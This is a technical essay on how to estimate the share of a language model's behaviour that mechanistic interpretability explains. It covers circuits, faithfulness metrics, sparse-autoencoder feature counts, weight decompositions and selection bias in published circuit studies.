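# Estimating how much of a language model's behaviour is mechanistically understood

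## Circuits, explanations and the fraction in question

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by identifying the internal computations behind its behaviour. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what those numbers jointly compute. Researchers have identified the mechanisms behind several specific behaviours in language models, such as copying a repeated phrase or completing a sentence with the right name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the disparity between what models do and what people know about how they do it. The size of that gap depends on what fraction of a language model's computation existing explanations cover.

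### How a transformer predicts the next token

The language models discussed here are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents this computation as a series of additions. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer in turn adds to this list, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training lowers the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is measured as cross-entropy,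 the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted mixture of the stream's contents there, transforms it and adds the result at the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to how active the neuron is. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads. Since every component adds to the same total, a researcher can compute how much one head contributes directly to the model's score for a particular word. A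 head's indirect effects are harder to trace, because it also changes the input to all later components.

Heads, neurons and MLP layers are components, the parts a network is built from, and they make awkward units of explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that neurons and attention heads tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each plays several unrelated roles. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. Researchers therefore also work with features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that often respond to a recognisable concept. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that learns to approximate a layer's activity using a few features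 from a large dictionary. The approximation loses some information, and the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

A circuit is a subset of components or features, together with their connections, that researchers believe is responsible for a given behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) represents the model as a directed graph, with components as nodes and direct causal pathways between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph.

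### One circuit and how to test it

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "John". The paper named this task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model assigned a higher probability to the recipient's name than to the giver's 99.3% of the time. The recipient's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

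Their explanation attributes a three-step algorithm to 26 heads in seven classes: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In the example, Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "Mary", attend to the first "Mary" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. Induction Heads use input from Previous Token Heads to produce much the same signal. At the final word, "to", S-Inhibition Heads read the signal and reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "Mary", so that the Name Mover Heads attend mainly to "John" and copy it to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the right answer, possibly to avoid high loss when the model is wrong. Backup Name Mover Heads do most of their copying when the regular Name Mover Heads are disabled.

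The evidence for such an explanation comes from ablation, which means replacing part of a model's activity with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. When the value comes from another input, the technique is called activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three runs. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and stores its internal activity, runs it again on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information (here, one with three unrelated names), and then repeats one of these runs with a single component's activity swapped in from the other. If putting a head's activity from the altered prompt into the original run removes the model's preference for "John", the head was necessary. If putting its original activity into the altered run restores the preference, the head was sufficient.

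The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the original activity. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and used averages instead, taken over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Such an average keeps the information that a name appears in a certain position but removes the information that one name repeats. When every head outside the circuit was ablated this way, the recipient's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. This percentage measures faithfulness, which is how closely a model reduced to the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. It applies only to the account of the attention heads, because the MLP layers kept running throughout.

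Rai and colleagues use a version of the measure that first subtracts what the model achieves with nothing left intact:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average lead of the right answer, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit ablated as well. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the model.

A small effect from ablation is poor evidence that a component did nothing in the intact model. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads from the same circuit together, the lead shrank by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying.

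### The fraction as a formula

The 26 heads are 18% of GPT-2 small's heads. Counted as pairs of a head and a position in the text, which is how Wang and colleagues count, the circuit takes up 1.1% of the total. Neither figure is the share of the model's behaviour that anyone understands. That share has to come from a weighted average:

U = Σ (wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

U is the understood share. The index i runs over a defined population of items, which may be predictions, behaviours, components or features. Each item has a weight wᵢ, such as how often it occurs, and a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 for its explanation. An item with no explanation scores 0. If scores can only be 0 (inadequate) or 1 (adequate), U is the coverage of the population.

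U can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose a model makes three kinds of prediction, which account for 90%, 9% and 1% of its output, and the explanations of them score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. U is 0.144 if the scores are weighted by frequency and 0.5 if they are weighted equally.

Each part of the formula can go wrong in a different way. A population that includes only behaviours people have named omits everything else the model does. Weights can count a rare sentence pattern as much as a skill the model uses in every paragraph. A sample is misleading when researchers pick the items that look easiest to explain, such as tasks with a clear algorithm, and then treat them as typical. And an explanation can score well for reproducing the model's output even when it does so by a different mechanism.

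The score needs the most interpretation because it has no single natural scale. Faithfulness, as Rai and colleagues define it, can exceed 1 when the circuit outperforms the model and can also fall below 0, so it must be converted before it can serve as sᵢ. One alternative is loss recovered, the share of the loss gap between an ablated baseline and the full model that an explanation closes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that one can interpret a network only to a chosen precision, under a chosen measure of precision. On that view, U is undefined until its user chooses both, and someone who wants safety guarantees will ask for greater precision and a stricter measure than someone who wants to steer the model roughly.

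### What "understood" can mean

The score needs a definition of what it measures as well as a scale. Researchers may claim to understand a behaviour because they have located the parts of the model responsible for it, can describe in human terms the algorithm those parts carry out, or can use that description to predict what the model will do on new inputs. The same circuit can score well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

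Finding a subgraph shows only where in the model a behaviour is computed. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats finding the minimal subgraph and giving its parts human-readable explanations as separate processes, and automation has so far mostly addressed the first. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, states explicitly that it automates only the search and does not interpret the components. Such a method outputs a list of heads and connections with a faithfulness score, but no explanation of what they do, such as "discard the name that occurs twice".

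A high faithfulness score also does not establish that the listed edges form a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in equal parts, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping 5% of the model's edges. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits extracted from each task separately failed on the other task, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit 0.12 on addition. So the combined circuit contained parts of two different mechanisms, which its faithfulness scores did not show. Something similar may happen within a single task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task and found that GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clusters, according to the order in which the names appear.

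Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure but were largely interchangeable in use. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A method that returns one of many equivalent subgraphs shows one place where the computation can run, which is useful, but it does not identify the mechanism.

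Describing how a model works requires more than matching its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's activity layer by layer. Wang and colleagues attempted this kind of matching. For example, they checked that the Name Mover Heads copy names. Given the state of the residual stream at a name, these heads put that name among their five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

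Prediction is the most demanding of the three and the closest to Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical ends. The indirect-object circuit has a mixed record on prediction. If a sentence such as "John was happy" is inserted between the two halves of the example, both names occur twice, and an algorithm that discards repeated names has none left to output. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that GPT-2 small would do worse on such passages, and it did. It gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the figure was 0.4%.

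The three-step algorithm did not predict how well the model would still do when both names were repeated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on new prompts of this kind and found that it preferred the right name about 89% of the time. The circuit on its own beat the full model, giving the right name a lead of 2.72 against 2.12, and of 3.17 against 1.23 when the recipient's name appeared three times. Nainani and colleagues traced the surplus to the ablation, which cuts the duplicate-detecting heads off from every position except the second mention of the giver. The isolated circuit therefore cannot detect that the recipient's name also repeats, and it always suppresses the giver's name. When they searched for a fresh circuit on the new prompts, they recovered all the original heads,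 with some added connections, even though the three-step algorithm did not carry over.

Locating the variables that a model computes with can still help predict its behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites work in which doing so made it easier to predict behaviour on variants of a task. It also raises the worry that a powerful search may find a variable that exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it, and only a test on other inputs can rule that out.

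## What to count: tokens, behaviours, components or features

Computing the weighted average U requires a list of items to weight and score. These could be the tokens a model predicts, the prompts people send it, the behaviours people have named, the model's components, the features extracted from it with a dictionary, or pieces of its weights. The resulting fractions measure different things, and one can be high while another is low.

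| Population | Does a complete list exist? | Possible weights | Question the fraction answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted tokens | Yes, for a chosen text | Equal, or the loss the model saves on each token | How many of the model's predictions on this text can researchers explain? |
| Prompts from real use | Only in the logs of whoever runs the model | How often people send them, or the harm a bad answer could do | How much of the model's everyday work can researchers explain? |
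| Named behaviours | No | Frequency, loss saved or stakes | How many of the model's skills can researchers explain? |
| Components | Yes | Equal, or the loss that ablation adds | How many of the model's parts have a known role? |
| Features | Only for one dictionary | How often they are active, or their effect on the output | How much of this dictionary can researchers interpret? |
| Pieces of the weights | Only for one decomposition | How often the model needs them | How much of what training put into the weights can researchers explain? |

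### What the weights do to the answer

Suppose a model has 1,000 behaviours and each occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/rank, so the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, and the tenth a tenth as often. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 is about 7.49, and its first ten terms add up to about 2.93. Explaining any ten behaviours covers 1% of the behaviours, but the ten most common make up about 39% of occurrences, while ten chosen at random make up only about 1% on average. About 90% of random selections include none of the ten most common.

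The returns also diminish quickly. The 24 commonest behaviours make up half of all uses, but reaching 90% takes about 470.

Weighting behaviours by their effect on loss gives a third answer. A behaviour's contribution is its frequency multiplied by how much it reduces loss each time it is used. A rare behaviour may reduce loss more per use because its output is harder to guess without it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) works through a case in which this reduction is −log p for a behaviour of frequency p. With that weighting, the ten most common behaviours in the example account for 22% of the total, down from 39%.

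Neither weighting accounts for the stakes of each behaviour. The rarest of the 1,000 behaviours makes up about one use in 7,500, so explaining it would barely change a frequency-weighted fraction, even if it were the only behaviour that could cause serious harm. Weighting by stakes requires someone to judge what matters, and two users of the same model may reasonably disagree.

### Tokens and prompts

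Tokens are the easiest population to define. Someone runs the model on a chosen text, and each position counts as one item. Giving every token equal weight means that each kind of prediction counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the text.

Weighting tokens by their loss greatly changes which tokens count most. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models, a family of open models of increasing size, on about 10 million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but they contributed little to the mean, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. A loss-weighted fraction would therefore depend mainly on tokens the model predicts badly, where there may be no successful mechanism to find. The reduction in loss relative to a simple baseline is a more sensible weight because it measures what the model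 achieves, though it requires choosing a baseline.

Researchers often filter tokens before they sample, so the resulting figure applies only to tokens that pass the filter. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose sparse features can each write to several layers. The modified model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts came from a random sample restricted to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" ones. When Michaud and colleagues looked for behaviours, they kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means the model gave the right token a probability of at least 90%, so no token could pass both filters on the same model.

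Testing on prompts from real use comes closer to measuring what most people want to know about a deployed model. The company that runs the model has the logs, but outsiders generally do not, so they have to use public text. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, used prompts that resembled training documents and came from an open dataset. Counting by prompt also requires a rule for combining tokens, because a single answer can contain hundreds of them. If researchers could explain 99% of tokens, and the gaps fell independently, the average share of tokens explained per answer would be 99%, but fewer than 1% of 500-token answers would have every token explained.

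### Letting the model supply the list of behaviours

There is no complete list of a model's behaviours, because people name only the ones they notice. There is also no standard for how finely to divide them, so "predicting names" could be one behaviour or fifty. One way around this is to derive the list from the model itself.

Michaud and colleagues start from a conjecture about what models learn, the Quantization Hypothesis. It has three parts. Prediction decomposes into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. Some quanta reduce loss more than others, so well-trained models learn them in roughly the same order. And the frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law, so that the k-th quantum is relevant to a randomly chosen token with probability

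pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first n quanta loses something on every token that needs a later one. Adding up the missing tail gives an excess loss proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and loss should fall with size as a power law with exponent α. Loss does fall in roughly this way. For the first six Pythia models, the measured exponent was 0.083, which implies that the frequencies of quanta fall with rank at a slope of −1.083 on a logarithmic plot. That is close to the 1/rank example above, except that the list has no end.

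To find actual quanta, Michaud and colleagues clustered predictions by their gradients. The gradient for a token is a measure of how much a small change in each model parameter would change the loss on that token. If a model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The method therefore computes the angle between every pair of gradients and groups tokens whose gradients are separated by small angles. This takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to 10,000 tokens and the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million non-embedding parameters. They sorted the tokens into 400 clusters.

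Many of the clusters showed a coherent behaviour. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually made for a consistent reason, but some followed a more abstract rule, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Another cluster contained line breaks in fixed-width text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) later explained in detail how a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicts these line breaks. Michaud and colleagues say that their clusters provide examples of skills for others to study, but not a mechanistic understanding of any of them.

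The 10,000 tokens also don't show how much ordinary text these clusters represent. Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens with a loss under 0.1 nats, and excluded those the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the passage, because such tokens were very common and clustered badly. The sample therefore leaves out hard predictions and a large class of easy ones. The clusters cover the whole sample only because the method assigned every remaining token to a cluster, whether or not that cluster was coherent.

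The sizes of the clusters offered a rough test of the power law. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, against the predicted −1.083. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and in a toy task where they had set the true slope to −1.4, the method returned about −1.1. An error of this size greatly affects estimates of coverage, though it matters little for the theory. If the law held at every rank, the ten most common quanta would account for about a fifth of all uses at the predicted slope and half at the measured one. The thousand most common would account for 46% or 83%. A researcher who had explained those thousand quanta could not tell from this evidence whether they covered most uses.

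A list of quanta also may not exist at all. The clustering assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several points as models grew, which under their hypothesis means that several quanta contribute to most predictions. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and allow that a smooth process might be a simpler account. If that assumption is wrong, the share of behaviours explained has no fixed denominator.

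Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, went further and built a circuit for each cluster. They used Pythia-70M, which is the same small model named by its full parameter count, and clustered tokens by the model's activity, its gradients or both. Most versions of the clustering used 8,192 tokens, and one used 100,000. They applied similar filters, keeping only tokens with a loss under 0.1 or 0.3 nats and excluding any that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier. For each cluster, they then estimated how much setting each SAE feature to zero would change the loss on the cluster's tokens, and kept the features and connections with the largest effects. The pipeline produced thousands of circuits with almost no human input.

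Nobody checked most of the automatic clusters and circuits. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on four grammatical tasks with hand-made data, but called evaluating the automatic results "an important open problem". They annotated two of the automatic circuits in full, and both combined distinct mechanisms. In one, the model predicts "to" before a verb. Some features detect words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and others detect an object in between, as in "They asked us to". In the second, the model continues numbered sequences, using general features that move from one number to the next and narrow ones that recognise a particular repeated pattern, such as "Chapter 3" appearing earlier in a list of chapters. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the number of clusters need not match the number of mechanisms.

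Rai and colleagues tested more directly whether clusters correspond to mechanisms. They grouped examples by which of the model's connections contributed to each prediction, extracted a circuit for each group, and compared the results with random groupings. The method easily separated different tasks. On a mixture of name completion and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, each of its seven clusters contained examples of only one task. Within a single task, the clearest cases were seven pairs of variants for which a circuit found on either variant failed on the other. The method put the two variants in different clusters in all seven pairs. In four of them, the clusters' circuits clearly worked on different variants, while random grouping produced such a separation in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to set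 the number of clusters within a task because the automatic criterion produced too many, so the method did not supply a count of mechanisms. They treat each cluster as a hypothesis to test, which seems right.

### Components

Components avoid the naming problem because the architecture defines them. A model with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer has 24 heads and 12,288 neurons. It is harder to decide when a component has been explained. A polysemantic head may have a well-documented role in one task and several undocumented roles elsewhere, so it would be inaccurate to score it as either explained (1) or unexplained (0).

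Weighting components is also difficult. Equal weights give a head that rarely does anything as much influence on the total as one that contributes to every sentence. Weighting each head by how much the loss rises when it is ablated avoids this problem, but undervalues heads that have backups, such as the Name Mover Heads in the indirect-object circuit.

### Why a count of features is unstable

Unlike the number of components, the number of features is not fixed, because researchers choose a dictionary's size before training it. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features for their 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many features may also rarely be active. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and between 12% and 45% of the features were active at least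 once on a test batch.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that larger dictionaries do not simply find more of a fixed set of features. The feature count may therefore not level off as dictionaries grow. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (its members do not break down further). The main challenge to treating features as canonical units is feature splitting, in which one feature from a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In one example, a feature for base64 text (computer data written as letters and digits) split into three, with one active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ordinary text.

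Splitting follows from how an SAE learns. Its training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for punctuation. A larger one could add a feature for commas and describe each comma with both, but a single feature for "punctuation, specifically a comma" represents it equally well with less activity. The broad feature therefore breaks up into features for commas, full stops and question marks. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows more generally that a dictionary keeps features stably when switching one off leaves the others free to take the same range of values. A broad concept and a special case of it violate this condition, because there are no commas without punctuation. Even a perfectly trained dictionary would therefore split such features.

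Feature absorption and hedging also make the count harder to interpret. In absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a narrower feature handles, so a "punctuation" feature might be active for all punctuation except commas. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also discusses hedging, in which a dictionary that is too small can merge correlated features into one. The review adds that when a feature splits, the narrower features may reflect real structure in the model, or they may only improve the dictionary's training objective.

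The size of a dictionary can greatly affect an estimate. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an earlier finding that, when researchers doubled a dictionary, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller one, but more sparsely. Suppose researchers had explained all 1,000 features of a dictionary and then trained one with 2,000. Even if their explanations also applied to every feature that resembled an old one, coverage would fall from 100% to 67% without any loss of knowledge. The fall would be partly informative, because the first dictionary had missed some concepts, but another doubling might lower coverage again.

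*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, whose length grows as the ruler gets shorter. The paper tested the comparison on small networks trained on three simple tasks, where the researchers knew roughly how many features there should be. The dictionary ranged from half to 16 times the size of the network's hidden layer. The count of features levelled off when the penalty on activity was at least 0.1, but kept growing when it was 0.01. At a penalty of 10, the features disappeared. A stable count is therefore possible in principle, but in a language model nobody knows the right count in advance, so it can't be used to choose the penalty. The paper concludes that counts made with identical settings are valid for comparing networks, but not as absolute numbers.

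Some quantities may have no natural number of features. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters it has written on a line as a curve in its activations, and that a family of sparse features divides this curve into segments. Counting these features separately counts one variable many times, and a larger dictionary of features could presumably divide the curve more finely.

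### Pieces of the weights

Another approach divides up the model's parameters instead of its activity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and trains them so that the model needs only a few on any given token. It allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which the model needed 9,972 at least occasionally and used about 205 at each position.

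Braun and colleagues tested whether this number depended on how many subcomponents were available by repeating the decomposition with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many as in the main run. The number of live subcomponents stayed roughly flat, and accuracy and sparsity hardly changed. For comparison, they trained cross-layer transcoders and transcoders that replace one MLP layer at a time, with dictionaries of 4,000 and 32,000 features. The transcoders used more features when their dictionaries were larger, and a further check indicated that they were splitting old features rather than finding new ones.

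The difference comes from a stricter test during training. An SAE can give each narrow context its own feature because the features for other contexts stay off. Goodfire's method requires that the subcomponents judged unnecessary on a token be removable in any combination, so training also runs the model with some of them left on. If a single mechanism had split into many near-copies, several would be on at once, their combined output would be too large, and the model's prediction would change. Training therefore penalises this kind of splitting, which an SAE's objective rewards.

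A flat count is useful to anyone who needs a denominator, and Braun and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed, including toy models with known mechanisms. All of these models are small, though, and different runs could find the same number of subcomponents without finding the same ones. The number of subcomponents is also not the number of mechanisms, since one mechanism may need several subcomponents, and Braun and colleagues rarely used their procedure for grouping them. Their training objective includes a penalty that encourages subcomponents to split into rarer ones, and they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice. The list of subcomponents also leaves out the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back, which hold about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters.

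Even with a stable list, the result depends on how the subcomponents are weighted. The first layer contains 37% of the live subcomponents but only 22% of those in use at an average position, while the last layer contains 35% of the live subcomponents and 45% of those in use. Explaining every subcomponent in the first layer would therefore count as slightly more progress than explaining every one in the last if they were weighted equally, but less than half as much if they were weighted by use.

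## Why the number of published circuits does not give the fraction

The literature describes circuits for indirect objects, comparing years, completing acronyms and a number of other behaviours, and the list keeps growing. It is tempting to infer that researchers now understand much of what language models do. But a behaviour gets onto the list only if someone chose to study it, found a satisfactory explanation and wrote it up. The expected length of the list is

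Σ aᵢ × sᵢ × rᵢ

where aᵢ is the probability that someone attempts behaviour i, sᵢ is 1 if current methods can explain it and 0 if they can't, and rᵢ is the probability that a success gets published. The share of behaviours that current methods can explain is the average of sᵢ alone, over every behaviour, including those nobody has tried. A hundred circuits could come from 100 attempts that all succeeded, or from 2,000 attempts of which one in twenty did.

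### Two models with the same hundred circuits

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each have 10,000 equally important behaviours. Current methods can explain 5% of A's behaviours and 60% of B's. Researchers can tell which behaviours these methods can explain, study only those, and publish 100 circuits for each model. For both models, every attempt has succeeded and 1% of the behaviours have been explained. Yet if the researchers now picked 100 behaviours at random from each model, they could expect to explain about 5 in A and 60 in B.

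Researchers sometimes misjudge whether a behaviour is tractable. Suppose they find 90% of the tractable behaviours promising, but also 5% of the intractable ones. A then has 925 promising behaviours, of which 450 are tractable, and B has 5,600, of which 5,400 are. To publish 100 circuits, researchers would need about 206 attempts on A and 104 on B. A record of failed attempts would therefore distinguish the models, but the success rates, 49% for A and 96% for B, would still overstate both fractions.

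### Weighting by the chance of selection

To estimate the fraction for all behaviours, researchers would have to try some unpromising ones too, and know how likely each behaviour was to enter the sample. They could then use inverse-probability weighting, a standard method in survey statistics:

Û = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ / πᵢ

Here Û is the estimate, N is the number of behaviours in the population, πᵢ is the probability of selecting behaviour i, and the sum runs over the behaviours in the sample. A behaviour with a selection probability of 1/25 appears in one sample in 25 on average and counts 25 times when it does, so its average contribution is sᵢ, the same as if researchers had studied every behaviour. If some behaviours matter more than others, each term is also multiplied by the weight wᵢ, and the total weight replaces N.

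Suppose researchers try one in five of the promising behaviours and one in 25 of the rest. On A, they would try 185 promising behaviours and succeed on 90, and try 363 others and succeed on 2. The raw success rate is 92 out of 548, or 17%. Weighting each success by the number of behaviours it represents gives 90 × 5 + 2 × 25 = 500 out of 10,000 behaviours, which is the correct 5%.

| | Model A | Model B |
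|---|---|---|
| Share of behaviours that current methods can explain | 5% | 60% |
| Published circuits | 100 | 100 |
| Success rate when researchers try only promising behaviours | 49% | 96% |
| Raw success rate when they try one in five promising behaviours and one in 25 others | 17% | 85% |
| Weighted estimate from the same attempts | 5% | 60% |

These results are averages, and the estimate from any one sample would vary around them. It would vary more as selection probabilities shrink. If researchers tried only one in 1,000 of A's unpromising behaviours, they would make about nine such attempts and usually fail at all of them, but a single success would raise the estimate by ten percentage points.

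Weighting cannot correct for behaviours that had no chance of being selected. If researchers never try unpromising behaviours, they learn nothing about 91% of A's behaviours or 44% of B's. Even after studying every promising behaviour, they could say only that the tractable share is between 4.5% and 95% for A, and between 54% and 98% for B. These ranges overlap, so the researchers could not be sure that B was the more tractable model.

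Nobody set the selection probabilities for published circuits in advance, and it is hard to see how anyone could reconstruct them. Some behaviours, such as those nobody has named, certainly had no chance of being selected.

### How researchers choose their tasks

Researchers openly prefer tractable tasks. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) set out the usual workflow, in which the first step is to choose a behaviour. It says that researchers most commonly choose a clearly defined one, because its circuit will be easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained to have few connections, and interpreted circuits by hand for three tasks "chosen for their apparent simplicity". Starting with simple tasks is a sensible way to develop a method, since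 a failure on a messy task could be due to either the method or the task.

Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study. They call this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They argue that it gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find a circuit for an arbitrary task. They also say that attempts to find arbitrary circuits have gone less well, but they cite only one reference for this and give no success rate. Their remark therefore indicates the direction of the bias, but not its size.

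Researchers also choose which model to study. Makou and colleagues note that most circuit studies have used GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M or toy models. A count that combines circuits from several models can't be used as the numerator of the fraction for any one of them.

Researchers publish little about their failures, though Anthropic has given a rough success rate for the prompts its researchers tried. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers usually go through several rounds of hypothesis and experiment before they are satisfied with an explanation, but their papers present only the final version. Papers can also omit details of how researchers selected data. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that reruns interpretability research and applied it to ten human-written code repositories and twenty projects by AI agents. Only the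 reruns revealed some of the criteria for selecting data. In one project, an agent replicating a circuit for acronyms had used only some of the examples to measure the correlation between the circuit's outputs and the model's. The rerun gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but many of these were software faults such as missing packages, so the figure does not show how many published circuits are wrong.

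Researchers tend to choose tractable behaviours to study, which probably makes models look easier to explain than they are. But selection could also make models look harder to explain, because researchers skip predictions that are too trivial for a paper, such as the second half of a stock phrase. These predictions are very common in ordinary text, so they could outweigh the hard ones in a fraction weighted by frequency.

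Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with the visual cortex. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers moved a single electrode through an animal's brain until they found a neuron that responded reliably to some image, and the resulting model of vision entered the textbooks. In slides from 2004, the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen estimated that such searches miss 50–60% of neurons because the cells fire too rarely, 5–10% because their signals are too small, and another 5–10% because they do not respond. Allowing for overlap, he called 40% a generous estimate of the share that researchers had adequately sampled. Searching this way also biases the measurements. If firing rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one spike per second, a search that finds only neurons above that rate finds 37% of all neurons and measures a mean of two spikes per second.

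The Allen Institute (2019) later led an analysis of nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, recorded while the animals watched simple images, photographs and film clips. Fewer than 10% behaved as the textbook model predicted. Of the rest, about two-thirds responded reliably but in more specialised ways than the model allowed, and about a third did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment. One of the study's leaders said that the earlier work had not been a mistake, but that the cells it described were a very small fraction of the total. Part of the gap may be because the textbook model was based on cats and monkeys rather than mice. There is no reason to expect the same percentage in language models, but the case shows that sound individual findings can be far from typical.

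### Whether automation changes the selection

Automated methods could produce circuits much faster than people can, but most of them still need a person to choose which behaviour to study. In *MechRL*, for example, a person has to choose the behaviour, build a dataset that elicits it and decide how to measure success before the program can search GPT-2 small for a circuit.

The program was trained on three behaviours, each in four variants: identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year ("The war lasted from 1812 to 18") and completing the documentation of a Python function. It was then tested on seven others, including gendered pronouns, acronyms and simple syllogisms. Nine of these ten behaviours already had published circuits. The exception was recalling a country's capital, which the paper included as a harder test. ACDC, the search method introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit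 Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.90 for all nine, but its best result for capitals was 0.72. The trained program reached 0.89 on capitals after some extra training on the task, still its lowest score among the seven. One would expect this pattern if published behaviours were unusually tractable, but a single behaviour chosen for its difficulty is weak evidence.

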